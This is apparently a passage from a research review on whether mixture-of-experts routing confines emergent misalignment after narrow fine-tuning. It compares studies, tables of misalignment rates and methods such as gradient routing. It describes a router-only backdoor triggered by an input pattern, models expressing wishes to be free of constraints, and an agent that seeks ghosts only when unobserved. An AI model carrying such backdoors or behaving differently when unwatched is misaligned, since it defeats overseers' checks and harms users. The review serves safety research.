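The test has several weaknesses. The experimenters ran each condition with a single random seed, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. A language model judged the answers from nine checkpoints. The experimenters checked the other 26 with keyword searches and manual inspection, but a keyword search can miss politely worded harmful advice. The test also had no matched dense model for comparison, so it shows that Nemotron resisted this training, but not that its experts were the reason.

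The experimenters favor the explanation that training on code changed mostly code experts and left the experts for conversation and safety alone. They did not record routing, so they did not test this. Separate experts also cannot by themselves explain why the model stayed aligned after full fine-tuning too, since that updated all 31.8 billion parameters, including those that every token uses. The separation may not have lasted either, because fine-tuning this same model on Hebrew left it with almost no language-specific experts.

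A few answers looked like a weak version of the effect. Among 10,800 answers from the fully fine-tuned insecure-code checkpoints, nine expressed a wish to be free of constraints. The original model and the secure-code versions gave no such answers. Eight of the nine were in JSON, a structured format common in programming.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but it still misbehaved on two of them when a system prompt about coding came first. The paper partly replicated this result on DeepSeek-V3.1, a mixture-of-experts model. A model can therefore score low for misalignment on ordinary questions and still misbehave when the prompt resembles its training data. In this report's terms, its misalignment is partly isolated rather than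 absent.

### Pairs of dense and mixture-of-experts models

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *When Thinking Backfires*, but did not study emergent misalignment. They matched four mixture-of-experts models with dense models of the same family, as closely as they could on training data, release date and active parameters. They fine-tuned all eight with LoRA on harmless mathematics data, then gave them 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 1 to 5, and they counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. This tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests, not whether it volunteers harmful views.

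The table shows the change in the rate of harmful responses, in percentage points, after training on each of two datasets. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In the other dataset, a language model rewrote the solutions to include lazy reasoning, such as seeking easy confirmation, but kept the results correct.

| Dense model / mixture-of-experts model | Experts active | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, experts | Lazy reasoning, dense | Lazy reasoning, experts |
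|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 8.70 | −0.05 | 22.17 | 21.07 |
| Phi-3.5-mini / Phi-3.5-MoE | 12.5% | 5.75 | 0.67 | 21.27 | 5.73 |
| OLMo2-1B / OLMoE | 12.5% | 0.29 | −0.42 | 0.29 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B / Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 11.28 | 14.18 | 7.66 | 36.00 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are less vulnerable. On average, this held for GSM8K and two other sets of ordinary mathematics problems, but much of the difference came from the Qwen pair. Without that pair, the dense models did better on two of the three sets. With lazy reasoning, the mixture-of-experts models did worse on average, mainly because of Mixtral.

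The GSM8K columns still give some support to the idea that sparser routing helps. The advantage over the dense partner is largest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest model, and Mixtral, the least sparse, has none. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because each model has a partner from the same developer. But Mistral-7B, which has no experts, also became much more compliant after GSM8K, so the Mistral family may have had weaker safety training. Four pairs are too few to separate these explanations.

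### Explanations that do not involve experts

Emergent misalignment is also weak or absent in many dense models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds for nearly all. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table gives the secure-code score minus the insecure-code score for eight of the models, so a positive number means insecure code left the model less aligned than secure code did. An asterisk marks a statistically significant increase in misalignment.

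| Model | Experts active | Total parameters | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.1% | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.1% | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.25% | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 6.25% | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | dense | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | dense | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 |
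| Qwen3-4B | dense | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and both are mixture-of-experts models with sparse routing. But Qwen3-30B activates the same share of its experts as Qwen3-235B, and gpt-oss-120b the same share as DeepSeek-V3.1, and neither showed an effect. The share of active experts is therefore not enough to predict whether a model becomes misaligned.

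These results also make the null result in Nemotron less surprising. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues, who found no misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B, a dense model, but about 42 percent misalignment from bad medical advice. Nemotron, with 30 billion parameters, therefore responded to insecure code as a dense model of similar size did. Bad medical advice is a more sensitive test. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, it lowered the alignment scores of all 12 models, dense and sparse, though some of that drop reflects prompts about people's safety, which overlap with the training data.

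Schreiber and Goldstein argue that size matters more than architecture. The increase in misalignment correlated with total parameters ($r = 0.67$ for code and $0.90$ for medical advice). But all the open models above 200 billion parameters were mixture-of-experts models, so there was no dense model of that size to compare them with. The pattern also mostly disappears if size is measured by the parameters activated per token. Qwen3-235B activates only about 22 billion, fewer than the dense Llama models with 70 billion.

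In another large study, reported in 2026, a researcher who posts as Jason worked with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney to test 12 models from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. The models above 1 billion parameters all had about the same misalignment rate. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered most. Across four sizes of Qwen3, four optimizers, four harmful datasets and two batch sizes, the choice of optimizer changed the misalignment rate by a factor of seven. Muon preserved alignment best and Lion worst, even when the runs reached the same training loss.

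Their partial explanation is that optimizers differ in how concentrated they make the LoRA update. Adam and Lion put most of the change into a few directions, while Muon spreads it almost evenly. When models were trained on insecure code with Adam, a penalty on concentrated updates removed all misalignment. SGD doesn't fit this explanation, since its updates were the most concentrated and the penalty made its results worse. The finding complicates comparisons between architectures, because LoRA may split the update over hundreds of small matrices in a mixture-of-experts model. This could change how concentrated the update is, but nobody seems to have checked.

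The length of training matters as well. Schreiber and Goldstein found that their models had learned 93 percent of the insecure-code task, on average, before misalignment appeared. After the same number of training steps, one model could be further past that stage than another, and the slower learner would look safer. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* also reports that low-rank and full fine-tuning produce misalignment of different breadth, so results from the two methods are hard to compare.

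Safety training is harder to rule out. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when Schreiber and Goldstein trained them on insecure code ($r = -0.60$). Starting alignment did not predict the gap between the secure-code and insecure-code versions ($r = -0.15$), which suggests that well-aligned models are more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Without a harmless control, a study could not separate this sensitivity from the specific effect of insecure code.

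### A direction that every expert reads

The main theoretical objection to isolation by routing is that misalignment may not be confined to particular experts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts that Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in the hidden states of separately fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned a dense Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice, then subtracted its average hidden state on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. When they added this vector to a middle layer of the original model, up to half of its answers were misaligned. Removing the vector from the residual stream of a model trained on advice about extreme sports cut misaligned answers from 20.2 to 4.5 percent, even though the vector came from medical training.

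In a mixture-of-experts model, the residual stream is the one thing that all experts have in common. If fine-tuning teaches some experts to add this direction $\hat d$ to the stream, every later attention layer and expert reads it, including experts that never ran on a training token. Their weights are unchanged, but they may already turn that direction into harmful text. For a token $u$, the push from the changed experts is roughly

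$$p_u \approx \sum_{l} \sum_{e \,\in\, S_{u,l}} s_{e,u}\; \hat d \cdot \Delta \mathrm{FFN}_e(h_u)$$

where $S_{u,l}$ is the set of experts that process the token in layer $l$ and $\Delta\mathrm{FFN}_e$ is the change in expert $e$'s output. Changes to attention add to this push without passing through any router.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a medical token passes through 60 changed experts and a contract token through 20. Each expert has a routing weight of 0.125 and adds 0.4 along $\hat d$, so the total push is 3 on the medical token and 1 on the contract token. If harmful answers appear at a push of 0.8, the contract answers are harmful too. Earlier in training, when each expert adds only 0.16, the pushes are 1.2 and 0.4, and only the medical answers are harmful. Partial separation would then delay emergent misalignment rather than prevent it. This would fit the finding that emergent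 misalignment appears late, after the model has learned its task, but no one has tested the idea in models with different routing.

Several studies support parts of this picture:

- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning moved hidden states in moderately to highly similar ways on training prompts and on evaluation prompts.
- Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced the behavior to features of the hidden state that represent personas.
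- Casademunt and colleagues, whose work *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* summarizes, removed chosen directions during training on insecure code. Misalignment fell about tenfold in one dense model and sixfold in another.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation for why misaligned behavior spreads and tested it in both dense models and gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. A model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so their directions overlap. If training strengthens a feature with direction $v$ by an amount $\eta$, a harmful feature with direction $w$ grows by about $\eta\, v \cdot w$. If the overlap $v \cdot w$ is 0.3, the harmful feature grows about 30 percent as much as the trained one, even though no training example involved it.

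Sparse routing might reduce that overlap. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found that models with a smaller share of active experts have more features with a single meaning. If sparse routing does reduce the overlap, misaligned behavior could spread less in sparser models even when every token passes through changed experts, but the paper does not test emergent misalignment.

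This objection has limits. A shared direction explains how misalignment spreads once a component writes that direction, but routing still affects how often the changed weights run on other text. The best evidence for the direction also comes from dense models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examines whether the same attention heads or other components cause the behavior in different fine-tuned models, which remains an open question.

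### A triggered behavior that depends on one expert

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* shows that changing only a model's router can introduce a bad behavior. The researchers froze every expert in OLMoE and trained only the router on contaminated data, so that the model gave a target response whenever the input contained a trigger. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same. Before this training, the router already tended to send the trigger to a particular expert, but that had no effect on the output.

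Across eight seeds, the model produced the target response on about 99.8 percent of triggered inputs. Masking the expert in each layer that ran most disproportionately on the trigger cut this to about 23 percent, while masking comparable experts did little. Most of the effect came from the same expert in layer 2. Training a router can therefore turn an existing routing pattern into a bad behavior without changing any expert.

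This is strong evidence of localization. Whether masking removed the behavior completely depends on how often the model would give that response anyway. With four possible answers, 23 percent would be about chance.

The behavior was also isolated in a narrow sense, since it did not make answers worse on inputs without the trigger. Isolating a triggered behavior is much easier than keeping training on insecure code from affecting unrelated conversation. A trigger is a recognizable pattern in the input, and early routers respond well to such patterns. Contaminated training data usually also includes clean examples with correct answers, which teach the model when not to misbehave. Narrow harmful data has no such examples. The study also measured only accuracy on clean inputs, and accuracy would not reveal a general change in disposition.

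### The experiment that is still missing

No study has compared matched dense and sparse models on harmful data while recording which experts run. The ideal study would pretrain a family of small models on the same text, with several levels of sparsity and two dense controls, one matching the sparse models' total parameters and the other their active parameters. A study with less compute could use released models from one family. The sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B is close to the dense Qwen3-32B in total parameters and to the dense Qwen3-4B in active parameters. All three have the same developer, so large differences in safety training are less likely, though still possible.

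The new experiment could follow the training procedure in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which fine-tuned and evaluated eight open models in the same way on thirteen datasets. It would need medical advice as well as insecure code, since code alone affects too few models of this size, and a harmless version of each dataset as a control. It would use the same optimizer for every model and compare checkpoints that have learned the task equally well. Separate runs would train only attention, only the experts, or both.

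Some questions should resemble the training data, because a model can pass the standard questions and still be misaligned in contexts like those it was trained on. Several seeds are essential, since Llama-3.1-70B's score in the table above doubled from one seed to the other. Telling a 2 percent rate from a 1 percent rate with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 independent answers per model, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

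The researchers would record routing on the training texts, the test prompts and the model's answers, before and after fine-tuning. They could use these records to compute the push $p_u$ on each test answer and see whether it predicts which answers are misaligned. They could then restore the original experts in the fine-tuned model while keeping the changed attention weights, and also restore the original attention weights while keeping the changed experts.

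| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The sparse model leaks less, and its changed experts push less on unrelated questions | Routing isolates the behavior to some degree |
| The sparse model leaks less, but the push is as large as in the dense model | Something else protects it, such as safety training |
| Misalignment remains after the original experts return | Attention or other shared weights carry it |
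| Misalignment appears later in the sparse model but reaches the same level | Routing delays leakage without preventing it |

The runs that train only attention serve as a baseline because they leave the experts unchanged. If misaligned behavior in these runs still spreads less in a sparse model than in a dense one, separate experts cannot be the explanation.

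## Models trained so that experts match domains

In the models discussed so far, experts acquired their roles as a by-product of training, but developers can also assign the roles. The router can choose experts once for a whole text, a label can determine which experts a text uses, or the training procedure can limit which weights a text may change. Developers of such models mostly wanted lower running costs, routing that humans can interpret, or a way to remove part of the training data afterward. Hardly any of them tested whether a disposition stays in the experts or weights they assigned it to.

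### One choice of experts for a whole text

Experts may divide text by syntax because the router assigns each token separately. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, reasoned that a router assigning whole sequences must respond to context, since it cannot send verbs to one expert and commas to another.

The models were small, with 295 million parameters and four experts in every layer, two of them active. The training text was either Wikipedia in four languages or English web pages. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.

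| Routing | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Per token, in every layer | 9.9 | 22.6 |
| Per sequence, in every layer | 10.7 | 25.0 |
| Per sequence, once for all layers | 11.6 | 25.7 |
| Dense model, same active parameters | 10.8 | 24.4 |

Choosing experts once per sequence removed most of the gains from using them. These models did about as well as the dense model or worse, whether they chose experts separately in every layer or once for all layers.

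Fan and colleagues tested the models on six MMLU subjects and found some specialization by topic, which they call "weak". Two of the subjects, global facts and management, had similar routing patterns. The experts did not separate languages, although languages are what ordinary pretrained models separate best. Even with perfect sorting, the experts used for different topics would have overlapped a lot, because two of the four experts are active at a time, so the average expert runs on half of all texts.

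A model whose router was left at its random starting values reached a perplexity of 10.6 on Wikipedia, about the same as a model with a trained router. Fan and colleagues suggest that the rest of the model adapts to whatever the router does.

*Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, despite the similar name. Each token still gets its own experts, but the tokens in a sequence share a budget. Normally, a model selects $K$ experts for each of $T$ tokens, or $TK$ in total. The new method keeps the $TK$ highest expert scores across the whole sequence, with at least one expert and at most $K + 2$ for any token. With three tokens and a budget of six, a hard token might get three experts, an ordinary token two, and an easy token one. During generation, later tokens don't exist yet, so the method compares each new token's scores with the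 stored scores of earlier tokens.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE with both kinds of routing on mathematics, code, summarization and law. The average score rose from 29.7 to 31.5 with eight experts per token, and from 14.5 to 22.0 with two. Tokens that were hard to predict got more experts. The method does not separate domains, and it may work slightly against separation because it spreads tokens more evenly over the experts.

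### Routers that people can inspect

Other researchers kept per-token routing but changed how the router computes its scores. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give each expert $e$ a learned anchor vector $a_e$ and score it by the angle between the anchor and the hidden state:

$$r_e = \tau \cos(h, a_e)$$

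The number $\tau$ sets how sharply the router prefers the best match. A person can see which anchors a token lies closest to. With the same training procedure, the model with this inspectable router had a perplexity of 12.57, slightly worse than the 12.45 of a model with an ordinary router. But its experts did not specialize by meaning. Between 44 and 54 percent of the specialization was still syntactic, and experts were about as coherent under either router. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that specialization depends on the training procedure, not on how the router computes its scores.

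*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) then combined a similar router with much smaller experts, 1,024 per layer. Each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction, so it can only push the model toward or away from one set of words.

This paper claims, from a single pair of prompts, that the word "bank" uses 86 percent different experts in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The model selects experts in three successive steps within each layer, and the overlap between the two contexts was 14.3 percent at the first two steps and 33.3 percent at the third. If each step selects four experts, as in one of the two versions tested, these values match one shared expert out of four ($1/7$) and two shared out of four ($2/6$). In that case, the 86 percent figure means that three of the four experts differed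 at two of the three steps. The words just before "bank" also differ between the prompts. When Olson and colleagues held the preceding words nearly constant over 1,000 pairs of sentences, a change of sense replaced at most about half an expert out of eight.

Ternovtsii and Bilak's tests that changed experts are more informative. Rewriting the output of an expert for place names cut the probability of geographic words by 46 percent on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. This shows both localization and isolation for one class of words. However, only about 15 percent of the experts had one clear category, and 65 percent mixed several. Blocking an expert for number words had no effect because the router seldom selected it on the test prompts.

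Both models are tiny. The one with the "bank" example has 76 to 84 million parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has several hundred times as many. The largest version of the other activates about 29 million parameters per token. Both were trained mainly on Wikipedia articles, which give experts little variety of domain or behavior to separate.

### Routing by label

A developer who knows what each text is about can choose the experts directly instead of leaving the choice to the router. Fan and colleagues note that routing by task has been common mainly in multilingual translation, where a label for the language pair accompanies the input. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kudugunta and colleagues (2021) on one advantage of task routing, which is that a task needing only a small, known set of experts can run faster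 without the rest.

*DEMix Layers* (2021) describes a model in which every layer has one feed-forward expert for each domain in the training data, while all domains share the attention layers. After training, a developer can mix the experts to handle an unfamiliar domain, add one for a new domain, or remove one to restrict an unwanted domain. The method requires each training text to be labeled with its source. It works best when the data has a few large domains, but real text has many small ones.

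Nandakumar and colleagues prove that a strict division of knowledge is possible in principle. In their simplified world, a task consists of sentence patterns, such as "X is in Y", and a table of facts, such as Paris–France and Madrid–Spain. They construct a one-layer model with one expert per task:

1. One attention head picks out the sentence pattern, and another picks out the subject, here "Paris".
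2. The router responds to the pattern and selects the expert for that task.
3. The expert looks up the subject in its table and predicts "France".

A task's expert needs at most $Ln + N$ neurons if the task has $n$ patterns of at most $L$ words each and every table has fewer than $N$ facts. For example, a task with five patterns of up to six words and fewer than 100 facts in every table needs at most 130 neurons, however many other tasks the model knows.

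The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In experiments on artificial data, tasks matched experts much more clearly when the training objective explicitly rewarded the match than with an ordinary objective. The construction depends on wording, because the router identifies a task only by its sentence pattern. The construction also separates only knowledge, and all tasks share the same attention and output weights.

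### How much separation is useful

Strict routing by label can make a model worse. Fan and colleagues expected sending each of their four languages to its own expert to help, but perplexity was 11.7, no better than the 11.6 of a learned router that also chose once for all layers. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, reports a likely reason.

Their testbed uses equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, which gives it clear domains for measuring specialization. The model has 32 experts and activates four per token, so each language can have four of its own. Tokens count as domain-specific if a classifier identifies their language correctly with high confidence, which excludes digits, punctuation and many names. A reference router sends domain-specific tokens only to their language's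 four experts and leaves the routing of other tokens to the model.

Prediction was worst when the router assigned every token to experts by language, and best when it did so for about half the tokens. Routing half the tokens this way also beat every learned router that Falke and colleagues tried. Some separation therefore improves a model, but complete separation hurts it, because much of any text needs the same processing in every domain.

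To score learned routers, the researchers defined routing purity:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $f_i^d$ is the share that come from domain $d$ and go to expert $i$. If an expert receives 60 Thai tokens, 20 Hindi and 20 Arabic, its term in the sum is 0.6. If it receives equal numbers from all eight languages, its term is 0.125.

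Purity counts only the domain-specific tokens. Under the best reference router it is 1 by construction, yet half of all tokens can go to any expert. If those tokens spread evenly over the 32 experts, then out of 800 tokens, 100 per language, each Thai expert would process 50 specifically Thai tokens and 50 general ones, about 44 of them from other languages. Fine-tuning that changed the Thai experts would then also affect how the model processes digits and punctuation in German text.

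The testbed also bears on the argument by Lasy and colleagues that load balancing over small batches prevents specialization. Falke and colleagues trained 98 versions of a model with 50 million active parameters, balancing over anything from 1 to 64 sequences at a time. When they balanced within single sequences, experts could be either pure or evenly used, but not both. Balancing over more sequences reduced this trade-off, and the number of sequences mattered much more than the choice among four balancing methods. In a model with 9.6 billion parameters, balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 also lowered the prediction loss, most of all on scientific and mathematical text. Developers can therefore make experts more specialized and improve prediction with the same change in training.

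### Experts trained on separate data

FlexOlmo goes further than routing by label, because each of its experts learns from one collection of data that nobody else needs to see. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, wanted organizations to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data, and to be able to withdraw later. The procedure is:

1. Train a dense model with 7 billion parameters on public text.
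2. Give each data owner a version with two experts per layer, both copies of the original feed-forward network. The owner freezes one copy and the attention layers, and trains the other copy on private data, along with that expert's row of the router matrix.
3. Put all the owners' experts next to the public one and stack their router rows into a single matrix.

Freezing the public copy keeps the separately trained experts compatible. In a first test, Shi and colleagues combined the public expert with experts for mathematics, code and educational text, and averaged the scores over eight groups of benchmarks.

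| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Experts trained without the frozen public copy, then combined | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture-of-experts model, same training computation | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture-of-experts model, same data | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart thus did not lower performance at equal computation, but lowered it by 3.7 points at equal data, where the ordinary model needed about twice the computation.

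The full version has eight experts, four of them active per token, and 37 billion parameters. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles, but its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. Removing the expert completely removes the influence of the news data, which isn't possible in an ordinary model, because that data never changed the attention layers, the public expert or the other owners' experts. One small exception is an optional final step that adjusts the router on public texts chosen to resemble the owners' data.

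This arrangement fully meets one of the two conditions for isolation, because the shared weights and the other domains' experts contain nothing learned from news. It only partly meets the other condition, that the news expert affect only news text. The router tends to choose the expert that matches the text, but it also often chooses the public one, and it must choose four experts for every token. If it used all eight equally, each would run on half of all tokens. The news expert can therefore affect text on any subject, and isolation is guaranteed only after someone deletes that expert.

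A dense model trained further on news alone fell from 55.9 to 36.4 on MMLU, while the full FlexOlmo model, which includes a news expert, scored 60.4. Routing therefore protected the model's skills, but as with fine-tuning selected experts, preserved skills do not rule out a disposition that spreads beyond the domain it was trained in. Shi and colleagues mention that a model could draw on toxic text for research on detecting toxicity but not in public products, though they did not train an expert on such text. Leaving out an expert would also help only if the developer knew beforehand which data taught the unwanted behavior.

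### Controlling which weights a text can change

Data owners can't separate what they learn from a single mixed dataset by training separate experts. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, instead lets all the text run through the whole network and restricts only the updates. For chosen activations $a$, the training code replaces $a$ with

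$$m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

The mask $m$ contains a number for each activation, usually 0 or 1, and depends on the training example. The function $\mathrm{stop}$ returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The expression always equals $a$, so the mask changes the backward pass but not the model's prediction.

Suppose that two neurons have activations $(2, 3)$ and that the mask for tokens about viruses is $(1, 0)$. The later layers still receive $(2, 3)$, but a virus token updates only the weights that feed the first neuron. After enough training, much of the model's knowledge of viruses should depend on that neuron, which a developer can delete.

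Cloud and colleagues tested this by training a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories. They added extra neurons, made stories about forests and trees update mainly those neurons, and then deleted them. Brief further training on the other stories repaired some of the damage. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. It also made the model worse at predicting all other stories, and this effect grew with the number of stories routed this way.

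Domain experts in the style of *DEMix Layers* failed the same test. If any forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest expert did not remove the ability at all, because those stories had trained the expert for everything else. Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call absorption. With gradient routing, the forest neurons also run on unlabelled forest stories and already predict them well, so training pushes the rest of the network less to learn the same thing. The strict separation in *DEMix Layers* prevents absorption, because the forest expert does not run on unlabelled forest stories.

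A larger test used a model with 700 million parameters. The mask sent updates from 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows the rise in prediction loss after the researchers deleted those neurons and after they then trained the model briefly on general text and two passages from the virology set.

| Text | After deletion | After brief retraining |
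|---|---|---|
| Virology and related biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| General educational text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deleting the 80 neurons at first hurt performance on general text more than on virology, so those neurons did much more than handle virology. The loss became selective for virology only after the repair. This selective loss also appeared on words that the mask had never covered (+0.17), which supports the idea of absorption, but it was small.

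These two experiments concern knowledge. The third, which uses an actual mixture-of-experts network, comes closest to testing a disposition. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent by trial and error to move around a grid of 25 squares, where it could end at a diamond, as they wanted, or at a ghost. The training signal showed only in some episodes which of the two the agent had reached, and the agent could tell in advance which squares were under observation. Ordinary training rewarded it for reaching either one when unobserved, so it learned to avoid ghosts under observation and to seek nearby ones otherwise.

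The gradient-routed network had two experts. In observed episodes, reaching a diamond updated only the diamond expert, and reaching a ghost updated only the ghost expert. In the remaining episodes, both could learn. After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert, and the agent headed for diamonds whether or not anyone could check. With 5 percent of squares observed, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation.

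Here a few labelled cases were enough to separate two tendencies that the agent otherwise mixed, and the separation extended to situations without labels. But going to the diamond and going to the ghost are separate behaviors, so either expert can steer the agent alone. Cloud and colleagues note that the method requires the remaining network to behave coherently after the deletion, which will not hold in general. By contrast, flattering and honest feedback on a poem require the same reading of the poem and nearly the same sentences, so an expert trained only on flattering examples would also learn much of what honest feedback requires.
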